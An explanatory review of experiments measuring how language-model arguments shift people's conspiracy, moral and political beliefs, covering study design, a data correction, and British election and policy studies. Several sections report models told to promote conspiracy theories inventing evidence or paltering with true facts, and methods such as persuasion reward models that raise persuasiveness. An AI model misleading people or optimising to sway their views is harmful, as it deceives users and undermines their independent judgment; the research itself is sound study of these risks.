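# Evidence that language-model arguments shift human moral and political judgments

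## How do researchers measure whether a model's argument changed someone's mind?

Large language models, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments in which these models argue with people, and the arguments change what people say they believe. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation of about eight minutes lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured an average shift of about 9 points on British political issues. The meaning of such figures depends on how researchers obtain them, and most of the experiments use some version of the same design.

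### The standard experiment

Researchers use a survey experiment, which is an experiment run inside a questionnaire. They randomly assign participants to see the argument or not. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment lets researchers interpret a difference between the groups as the effect of the argument plus random noise.

Researchers first ask the persuadee, the participant whose view the model will try to change, to rate one or more statements. In their political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one issue and asked them to rate their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100. People who believe conspiracy theories differ in what they believe and why, so in 2024 Costello and colleagues asked each participant to describe a theory they found credible and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an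 OpenAI model, condensed the answer into one sentence, which the participant then rated from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true").

Software then randomly assigns some people to receive an argument and the rest to a comparison group. In the best designs, the comparison group also talks to a model, but about something else, because talking to a capable model might shift opinions whatever it argues. This is called an active control. Costello and colleagues assigned 40% of their participants to chat about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. An active control was especially important in *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment with six models and twelve topics, because half of the topics concerned relations between people and chatbots. Its control group discussed travel.

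Participants either read a static message or have a live dialogue with the model. A static message is a fixed text that the participant reads once; Hackenburg and colleagues used 200-word messages. In a live dialogue, the model answers each reply, so it can address that participant's own objections. The researchers steer the model with written instructions that the participant does not see. In the 2024 conspiracy study, those instructions included the participant's own reasons and first rating, and the dialogue lasted three rounds. The political dialogues could last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

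The participant answers the original question again immediately afterwards. If the model argues for a position with some people and against it with others, analysts must reverse the scale for one group, or the two shifts would cancel out. The usual method, described in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), is to subtract the rating from 100 when the model tries to lower it, so that a higher number always means more persuasion. A few teams also measure an action that demands more of the participant than moving a slider. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the model tried to get people to sign a petition, and the researchers recorded who signed.

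In some studies, researchers follow up by asking the same people the question again days or months later. Costello and colleagues did this after ten days and after two months, and Hackenburg and colleagues did it after one month. Persistence is the share of the original effect that remains at the follow-up.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people rate a proposal to lower the voting age (all the numbers here are invented). Half of them then talk to a model that argues for it, and half talk to a model about travel. The treated group's average goes from 50 to 62 and the control group's from 50 to 51. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

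(62 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 11 points.

The control group's one-point change estimates how much ratings would have shifted without the argument, through second thoughts, careless clicking or the experience of using a chatbot. Many analysts compare only the second ratings, 62 against 51, and adjust statistically for the first. When both groups start at the same rating, as they do here, this gives the same 11-point effect as comparing the changes.

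Researchers also express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 before the conversation, an 11-point effect is 11 ÷ 25 = 0.44 standard deviations. A standard deviation of 25 is realistic. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the starting attitudes of 1,500 people averaged about 50, with a standard deviation of 25 to 26.

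Standardised figures let researchers compare studies that use different scales, but they can mislead. Conspiracy experiments usually admit only people who rate their theory at 50 or above, so starting ratings are confined to the upper half of the scale. In one of the two experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the main group's starting ratings had a standard deviation of only 15.6, so an 11-point change would equal 0.71 standard deviations. A large standardised effect on conspiracy beliefs beside a modest one on politics may therefore partly reflect who was eligible. Percentages can also mislead. Headlines tend to use the percentage when belief falls from 80 to 64, which is a 20% reduction but a change of 16 points on the scale.

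The reliability of the 11-point estimate depends on how many people took part. With 500 people in each group, the second ratings alone would give a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With 50 in each group, it would be about 10, so the true effect could be anywhere from 1 point to 21. Adjusting for first ratings narrows these ranges. But even with a large sample, researchers can't tell from the average alone whether everyone moved 11 points or one person in five moved 55. Some therefore also report how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale, from thinking a claim probably true to thinking it probably false.

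Researchers measure persistence by repeating the comparison later. If the treated group is at 56 and the control group at 51 after a month, the effect has fallen from 11 points to 5, which is a persistence of 45% (5 ÷ 11).

### Three kinds of judgment

The experiments test three kinds of judgment. A factual belief is about how the world is or was, such as whether officials rigged an election. A political attitude is support for a policy, party or candidate. A moral judgment is a view about what someone ought to do, such as whether a doctor may lie to spare a patient distress.

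A fact-checker can examine what a participant rates only when it is a factual belief. A person becomes more accurate when a model talks them out of a false belief, and less accurate when it talks them into one. Support for a higher minimum wage can't be checked this way, because it depends both on what the policy would do and on how much a person cares about wages, prices and jobs. Evidence about the policy's effects doesn't settle how to weigh them. Moral judgments are even harder to check, because two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about what is right.

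Researchers can also check, in any kind of conversation, whether the model's claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from political conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Such ratings show whether the model argued honestly, but not whether the person it persuaded ended up with a better opinion.

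*DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as a substitute standard. In these polls, organisers survey a group of citizens, give them balanced briefing material and time to discuss it, and survey them again. The benchmark compares the opinion shifts that models cause with those found in earlier deliberative polls. Similar shifts would be reassuring only to someone who already trusts the way deliberation changes opinions.

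### What can go wrong

Participants who answer the same question before and after reading an argument may guess that the researcher hopes for a change and supply one, which researchers call an experimenter demand effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated how much this could matter by changing what participants believed the researcher wanted. Over 11 classic tasks, their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In the worked example, that would be about 3 of the 11 points, enough to shrink the effect but not to eliminate it. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, told some of their participants what the researchers expected, in studies with more than 12,000 people, and the treatment effects did not change. Even paying participants to answer as expected did not reliably produce the expected answers.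 De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the field in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to address the problem.

None of that work was about chatbots, but studies that disclose a model's persuasive intent give a partial check. If people shifted only to be agreeable, learning that the model means to persuade them should, if anything, make them shift more. When Costello and colleagues gave such a warning in 2026, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without it. Their comparison could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more, so it cannot rule out an effect of the warning. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion, which suggests that people were more wary than eager to please. Still, telling people the model's purpose is not quite the same as hinting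 at what the researchers hope to find.

Regression to the mean can look like persuasion. People's ratings vary a little from one moment to the next. If a study admits only people who give high ratings, some of them will have rated higher than they usually do, and their next rating will tend to be lower. A study that only compared ratings before and after the argument would count that drop as persuasion. Researchers can measure the drop with a control group selected by the same rule. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group and by 14.6 in the group that received the counterarguments.

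Dropout is harder to dismiss, because random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people stay in the study. If people the model irritates quit, those who remain will seem more persuadable than the original group. In that same experiment, 5.1% of people left during or after the counterargument dialogue, compared with 2.4% in the control conversation and 0.8% in a version with a single message. Researchers commonly include the people who left in the analysis and assume that the argument did not change their views. Costello and colleagues found that this reduced the effect from about 13.1 points to 12.5. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some sign that the losses differed between conditions, but their main results held under the same assumption. The assumption is cautious but not the worst case, since some of the people who left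 could have moved away from the model's position.

The results may not apply to the wider public, because most participants come from commercial panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, whose members answer surveys for money. The second experiment in *Just the Facts* began with 2,082 people, but only 903 were included in the analysis. The researchers excluded people who used a phone, described no conspiracy theory, rated their belief in their theory below 50 or failed an attention check, among other reasons. Exclusions based on answers given before the conversation do not bias the comparison between groups, but they narrow the population to which the result applies. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their paid American volunteers might not resemble other believers, especially people active in conspiracy groups. They also found an effect of 11 points on a panel of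 less attentive respondents, which shows that the result does not depend on unusually diligent survey-takers, but does not show what happens among people who would never take the survey.

### From raters' labels to a model's behaviour

These measurements also matter for training language models, which depends partly on human judgments that arguments might shift. Raters are people, usually paid, who judge model outputs or cases to produce training data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its July 2026 document on Claude Opus 5 that crowd workers help improve its models by selecting preferred answers, evaluating safety and probing for failures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* also lists human trainers as a source of training information.

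Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated into September 2026) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a rater two answers and asking which is better. These preferences are used to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people will approve of. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

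A common version of the reward model gives each answer a score *r* and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that about 73% of raters will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The formula has no term for why a rater chose A, so a choice based on careful thought counts as much as one based on pleasing phrasing. The trained model will carry either kind of preference over to answers that no rater sees. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

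This procedure is now only one part of a model's later training. For mathematics or code, developers can often reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Human preference matters more where no such check exists, as with tone or contested moral questions.

For such questions, some people propose collecting reflective labels, which are judgments that raters give after getting information, hearing arguments and having time to think. A first reaction may come from misreading a sentence or not knowing a fact, and a model trained on first reactions learns those mistakes too. They argue that if the aim is to capture what people value, the judgment people would stand by after looking into a matter is a better guide. Pollsters run deliberative polls for much the same reason.

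Raters need information and arguments to form a considered view, and a language model can supply them far more cheaply than a panel of experts. The model's arguments may then partly shape that view. Researchers can look for this by also collecting unassisted labels, which raters give before, or without, seeing any model argument. The gap between assisted and unassisted labels mixes the effect of the argument with the effect of thinking for longer, so the comparison also needs a control group of raters who get the same facts and the same amount of time, but no argument from a model.

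## Can a model talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and into them?

Psychologists often treat conspiracy theories as the standard example of beliefs that evidence can't shift. On one influential account, people hold them because they satisfy a need for control, certainty, security or a sense of being different from others, so counterevidence doesn't address the reason they believe. In 2024 Costello and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the counterevidence had been too generic. Committed believers tend to know a lot about their theory, and a leaflet written for everyone will miss most of the evidence that any one of them relies on. A model can respond to that person's specific evidence in a live dialogue.

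### The 2024 experiments

Costello and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in conspiracy theories. In Study 1, after three rounds of dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Participants had first rated a list of 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which might have suggested ideas to them, so the researchers dropped the list in Study 2, where the effect was 12.3 points. The headline figure of 20% comes from the treated groups alone, whose belief fell by 21% in Study 1 and 19% in Study 2, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups.

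These effects, 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, are much larger than the average of 0.16 for earlier interventions, according to a meta-analysis that the paper cites. The narrow range of starting ratings explains part of the gap. Many of the earlier studies also had a different aim, such as making people resistant to theories they had not yet adopted.

Most participants still believed their theory after arguing with the model, though often less strongly. In Study 1, 27.4% of the treated group ended up rating their theory below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

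The effect was also smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview, and the low end of the margin of error was close to zero. Among the tenth of participants who believed the most conspiracy theories, the effect was 9.1 points. People who trusted AI and public institutions changed their beliefs more than people who didn't. The effect varied fairly little by subject, at 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 for theories about COVID-19.

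Almost all of the effect in Study 1 persisted. Participants' belief differed from its level at the end of the conversation by an estimated 0.6 points after ten days and less than 0.1 after two months. About a third of participants had dropped out by the second follow-up, at almost the same rate in both groups, and the treated participants who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. Costello and colleagues also recalculated the effect as if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original rating, and it was still 12.7 points. That calculation assumed a 14% dropout rate, which is close to the rate at ten days but less than half the rate at two months, so it is stronger evidence for the shorter period.

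The model argued against one theory, but belief in others fell too. Average belief in the 15 listed theories fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the treated group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. For theories that each participant had believed at the outset, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group.

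Evidence about behaviour is thinner. Treated participants in Study 2 said they were more likely to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not clearly less willing to join a protest in support of it, though few had been willing beforehand. Costello and colleagues also tried to measure action by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking whether the participant would sign. But some petitions did not oppose the theory. A participant who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, might get one that demanded more openness about aliens. When crowd workers judged 404 of the petitions, most raters agreed that the petition opposed the theory in only 199 cases, and the researchers discarded the measure.

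A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model had made in sample conversations on the 11 main topics and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This is a small sample from a very large number of conversations, and checking claims one at a time would not reveal a misleading omission. Another sign that the model's arguments followed the evidence came from the roughly 1.2% of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief did not detectably fall, and the effect differed from the effect on other conspiracy beliefs, but with so few people the estimate ranged from a drop of 39 points to a rise of 52.

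### The correction

By mid-June 2026, when Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026) covered the story, the journal *Science* had attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal looks into it. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, wrote that the code that produced the published results applied different screening rules from those in the manuscript, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. As a result, other people had trouble reproducing some of the paper's exact values. The authors gave *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

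In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said that none of the findings or conclusions would change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The replications are more helpful to an outsider because they test whether the effect happens again with new participants, while a reanalysis can only show that the original data support the original claim.

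Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data on Dryad, a public research archive, on 29 September 2026. The record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), lists 748 participants for Study 1, down from 774, and 1,346 for Study 2, down from 1,553. Its abstract now counts 2,044 believers with complete ratings before and after the conversation, down from 2,190 in the paper. The fall of about 20% is unchanged, as are the claims about two-month persistence and unrelated conspiracies. A companion package on Zenodo, another archive, contains the detailed list of changes. The point estimates given above come from the original analysis and may differ slightly in the corrected one, since Study 2 lost about 13% of its participants.

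### Antisemitic theories and breaking news

Conspiracy theories about Jewish power are centuries old and tied to religion, ideology and prejudice, so they should be harder to dislodge than doubts about the moon landing. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether talking to a model could weaken such beliefs. The experiment, run in January 2025, included 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. One group discussed its theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Another talked to the model about working from home. A third only read a statement that its belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterargument.

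The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the working-from-home conversation and by 9.3 points relative to the bare statement. The statement made the researchers' preferred answer obvious, so if participants had only been avoiding the embarrassment of giving an antisemitic answer, it should have worked about as well as the dialogue.

Across the whole sample, the dialogue made no significant difference to how favourably people viewed Jews. But among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control conversation. Conspiracy belief fell less among the people who were most hostile to Jews or who believed most strongly in the six theories, much as in the 2024 experiments.

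When 896 of the participants returned more than a month later, Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the change in belief remained. They based this figure on how well each person's immediate change predicted the change a month later, rather than on a comparison of the treated and control groups at both times. The effect looks more durable in the raw averages. Belief in the debunking group fell from 82.3 to 67.4 straight after the conversation and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so four fifths of the drop remained. But belief in the control group had also fallen by then, without any argument, which reduced the difference that could be attributed to the dialogue.

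A model can draw on decades of published rebuttals when it argues against an old conspiracy theory, but not when the event is only a few days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, with 789 Americans who held conspiratorial views of it. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with a model lowered belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading a fact sheet or chatting about something irrelevant, a considerably smaller effect than in the 2024 study. After the second attempt on Trump's life two months later, the treated participants were half as likely as the others to believe a conspiracy theory about it.

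The researchers repeated the experiment after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, bringing the total to 1,514 people, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. For these experiments, they told a chatbot built on Google's Gemini models to admit when it had too little information to reach a conclusion. It also asked questions that prompted people to examine their reasoning. Because it had few facts to offer, it had to rely more on pointing out how little anyone yet knew.

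### Do psychological needs keep the beliefs in place?

Costello and colleagues argued in 2024 that their results call needs-based theories into question, because people who believe for comfort should not be persuaded by facts. Daniel Toribio-Florez, a psychologist at the University of Kent, disagreed in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024). Needs-based theories propose that meeting someone's need for certainty, security or self-esteem may help to prevent or reduce conspiracy belief. A successful argument doesn't contradict that, and he thought it was too early to rule out interventions that address needs alongside ones that supply facts. He also pointed out that the effect is modest for the most committed believers. Someone whose confidence falls from 95% to 85%, for example, has some doubt but still believes the theory.

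The disagreement is partly about how strong a claim the needs theorists are making. The experiments count heavily against the claim that needs make believers immune to evidence. They barely test the weaker claim that needs help explain why people adopt these theories and keep believing them, because nobody measured the participants' needs or tried to satisfy them. Someone whose need was still unmet might drop one theory and pick up another, but the spillover results are evidence against a quick substitution, since belief in the other theories fell and was still lower two months later. The results don't show what happens over years, or what happens to the majority who never stopped believing.

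In Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist also at Kent, said he expected debunking chatbots to become the subject of new conspiracy theories, which would scare off the people they are meant to persuade. The researchers conceded that few entrenched believers are likely to seek out such a conversation.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

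All of these experiments asked a model to argue against theories that are nearly always false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether arguing for the truth made models more persuasive, in four studies with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue that it was true or that it was false. Recruiting uncertain people mattered because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion, so comparing them would have mixed those differences with the effect of the argument. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so a participant who moved towards a theory was almost always becoming less accurate.

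The study had no control group because control groups in earlier studies had hardly changed their beliefs, so its figures are changes from before the conversation to after it. The comparison between talking people out of conspiracy beliefs and into them is still properly randomised.

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The sizes of the two effects were not statistically distinguishable. People who started out uncertain were about as easy to mislead as to inform, so a change in their belief didn't show whether the model was right.

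Large shifts were more common after debunking, however, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points against it, while 7% of those who heard the case in favour moved that far towards it. The misleading model left many people thinking there might be some truth in the theory, while the debunking model persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely. The researchers looked at the distribution only after seeing the data, though they found the same pattern in Study 4.

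Participants in Study 1 also liked the misleading model better. They rated the strength of its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the debunking model, found it more collaborative and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose after either conversation, slightly more after the misleading one. One reason may be that people chose theories they found partly credible, so the misleading model's arguments supported what they already partly believed. The standard GPT-4o in Study 2 got similar ratings. In a pooled analysis of all four studies in the same paper, however, the debunking model got higher ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the individual results.

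Because the researchers had deliberately misled people, they told everyone what had happened before the study ended and used a second conversation to rebut the false claims. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in Study 2 began at 49% confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, reached 99% after GPT-4o gave them invented evidence, and ended at 10% after the correction.

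Conditions were very favorable for the correction, which came immediately, addressed the exact falsehoods the person had just read, and came with an admission that the model had been misleading them. Someone misled outside a study would rarely get any of these. Because every participant was corrected before leaving, the experiments can't show how long an induced false belief would have lasted.

### Telling the model to be truthful

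GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference. In Study 2, the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and beliefs shifted about as much as in Study 1. In Study 3, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The rise in belief after promotion shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall after debunking stayed at 11.0.

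| Model | Change when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | Share of claims that were false when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without most safeguards (Study 1) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint (Study 3) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
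| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 (Study 4) | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The constraint reduced the model's effect in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model had been told to promote the theory, it didn't, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Often it started by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Where it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides, but their figures suggest a more even split. Sixty-four per cent of 11.9 is 7.6 points, so a little over half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 seems to come from weaker persuasion and the rest from the changes of side. This calculation is rough, because the model may have complied more readily when the theory was more plausible.

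Truthful claims could still mislead. Even in the quarter of Study 2 conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as in the study as a whole. The paper's term for this is paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A model can palter by stressing a suggestive fact, leaving out context, or placing two true claims side by side so that they seem connected. Telling a model to be accurate stops it from inventing evidence but not from using these methods. Fact-checkers who go claim by claim would find little wrong. A model with web search produced the accuracy scores, so they are better suited to comparing conditions than to judging any single claim.

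Study 4 used four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers kept the developers' default safeguards but told the models that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the instruction to promote the conspiracy theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 promoted it in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to, argued against it in 63% and declined in 16%. Belief among participants in these conversations fell by 14.0 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction.

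In the pooled data from the four studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political identification and religiosity made no reliable difference.

Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would publicly share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. After the misleading conversations, willingness to share a supporting post rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. This difference between the debunking and misleading conversations appeared even among participants whose private belief had not moved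 towards the model's side, which suggests that people are more careful about what they would say in public than about what they will consider in private. The posts were hypothetical because the researchers did not want to add real conspiracy theories to the internet.

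## How much do models shift political opinions?

Support for a candidate depends on values and party loyalty as well as facts, and campaigns usually struggle to shift it. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how much political advertising changes vote choice.

### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a conversation with a model could do more. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who first indicated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly assigned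 each person to a model that promoted one of the two candidates. They told the model to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the participant's views while it argued. The conversation lasted three rounds, and participants knew the model would try to persuade them.

The American shifts were small, though large by the standards of presidential campaigns. Two months before the election, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). People who already favoured the model's candidate became only slightly more supportive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", but 3.9 points is roughly four times the effect of traditional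 advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections. Models were more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality.

Voters in the other two countries, Canada and Poland, moved much further. The model argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre to 1,530 Canadians, and for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki to 2,118 Poles. People who opposed the model's candidate shifted by about 10 points. A smaller experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, also produced double-digit effects.

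The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand said that roughly one in ten respondents switched in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States. For anyone interested in elections, this question is more useful than the ratings, because the size of a change in rating doesn't show whether a vote changed. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 5 to 15 has moved 10 points and will still vote for Trump, while someone near the middle of the scale might switch after moving two or three.

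Rand acknowledged that participants' answers are not votes. Participants answered just after hearing one side's case, with no reply from the other campaign. The Americans still had two months of news and advertising ahead of them, and only about a third of the effect remained after one month.

If rival campaigns used equally persuasive models on similar numbers of people, many of the switches would cancel out, so one person in ten switching does not mean that a campaign could gain ten points in an election. A campaign would gain only if it reached more people than its opponent or persuaded them more effectively. The researchers randomised which candidate the model promoted so that the study would not favour either side. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris model moved Trump supporters more than twice as far as the pro-Trump model moved Harris supporters, but that could reflect the arguments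 available to each model or the people who heard them.

### From single messages to conversations

Earlier political experiments mostly used static messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* measured whether static, model-written messages changed people's support for a range of policies, including polarised ones. Previous research had often shown that people judged model-written messages favourably, which does not establish that the messages changed their views.

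*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with messages customised to the reader and with interactive exchanges designed to make people think harder about the issue. All were about equally persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found that increasing model size brought diminishing gains in persuasiveness when the model wrote a single message. On this evidence, a political campaign would have had little reason to pay for a larger model, personal data or a live chatbot.

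Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain with 76,977 adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They took some issues from the polling company YouGov and had GPT-4o draft others across 15 policy areas, half with liberal positions and half with conservative ones. They randomly varied the model, its instructions and its access to personal information, so they could estimate how much each contributed to persuasion.

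GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in live conversation than in a static message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive. These gains were 41% and 52% of the static messages' effects, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. Smaller studies may have found no clear advantage for conversation because a difference of around 3 points is easy to miss with a few hundred people in each group. The experiments also covered different issues and built their conversations differently, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

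### What made the British models more persuasive

| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Training with ten times as much computation | 1.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies with a persuasion reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies with a persuasion reward model (developers' own models) | 0.6 |
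| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | 0.3, not statistically significant |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues measured model size by the amount of computation used in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. To compare sizes fairly, they took open models (those with public parameters) of different sizes and gave them all the same further training in conversation. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Across all the models they tested, the figure was 1.6 points. The full set spanned more than four tenfold increases, so the difference between the smallest and largest models would be over 6 points.

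Among models that companies had already refined with their own methods, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Each tenfold increase in size added an estimated 0.3 points to the shift in opinion, with a margin of error from −1.2 to +1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, which were both probably much larger.

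Post-training is everything developers do to a model after that first stage, including the training on human preferences described earlier. The researchers tried two ways of using it to increase persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their earlier study had no clear effect. They then trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the participant's opinion. Before each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Ordinary training also uses reward models, but this one predicted opinion change instead of approval, and the software used its scores to pick replies without retraining the persuading model.

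This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, which suggests that someone without access to a leading model could still build an effective persuader. The gain for companies' own models was much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models produce more uniform replies, which would give the reward model less variety to choose from.

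The researchers' conclusion that post-training matters more than size rests heavily on the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o. They treated the versions as equal in size and attributed the difference to post-training. This is plausible, but they could not check it because OpenAI does not disclose how it trained either version. At least for the companies' models, the researchers' own reward model added less than would be expected from a further tenfold increase in computation.

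Changing the models' instructions was an easier way to increase persuasion. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, including a basic one to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a gain of 27%. Some techniques that persuasion researchers have recommended to human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length. Techniques that work for a volunteer talking to someone in person may not suit a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot.

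Personal data made little difference. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's first rating and written explanation of it. More elaborate versions added details such as age, gender, education and party, and used them in training or in choosing replies. No version added more than 1 point. This is somewhat reassuring about microtargeting (designing political messages for particular kinds of people), but it doesn't show that responding to the individual is useless. The experiments tested what a personal profile adds for a model that can already read and answer what the participant types. Those answers may partly explain the advantage of live dialogue over a static message.

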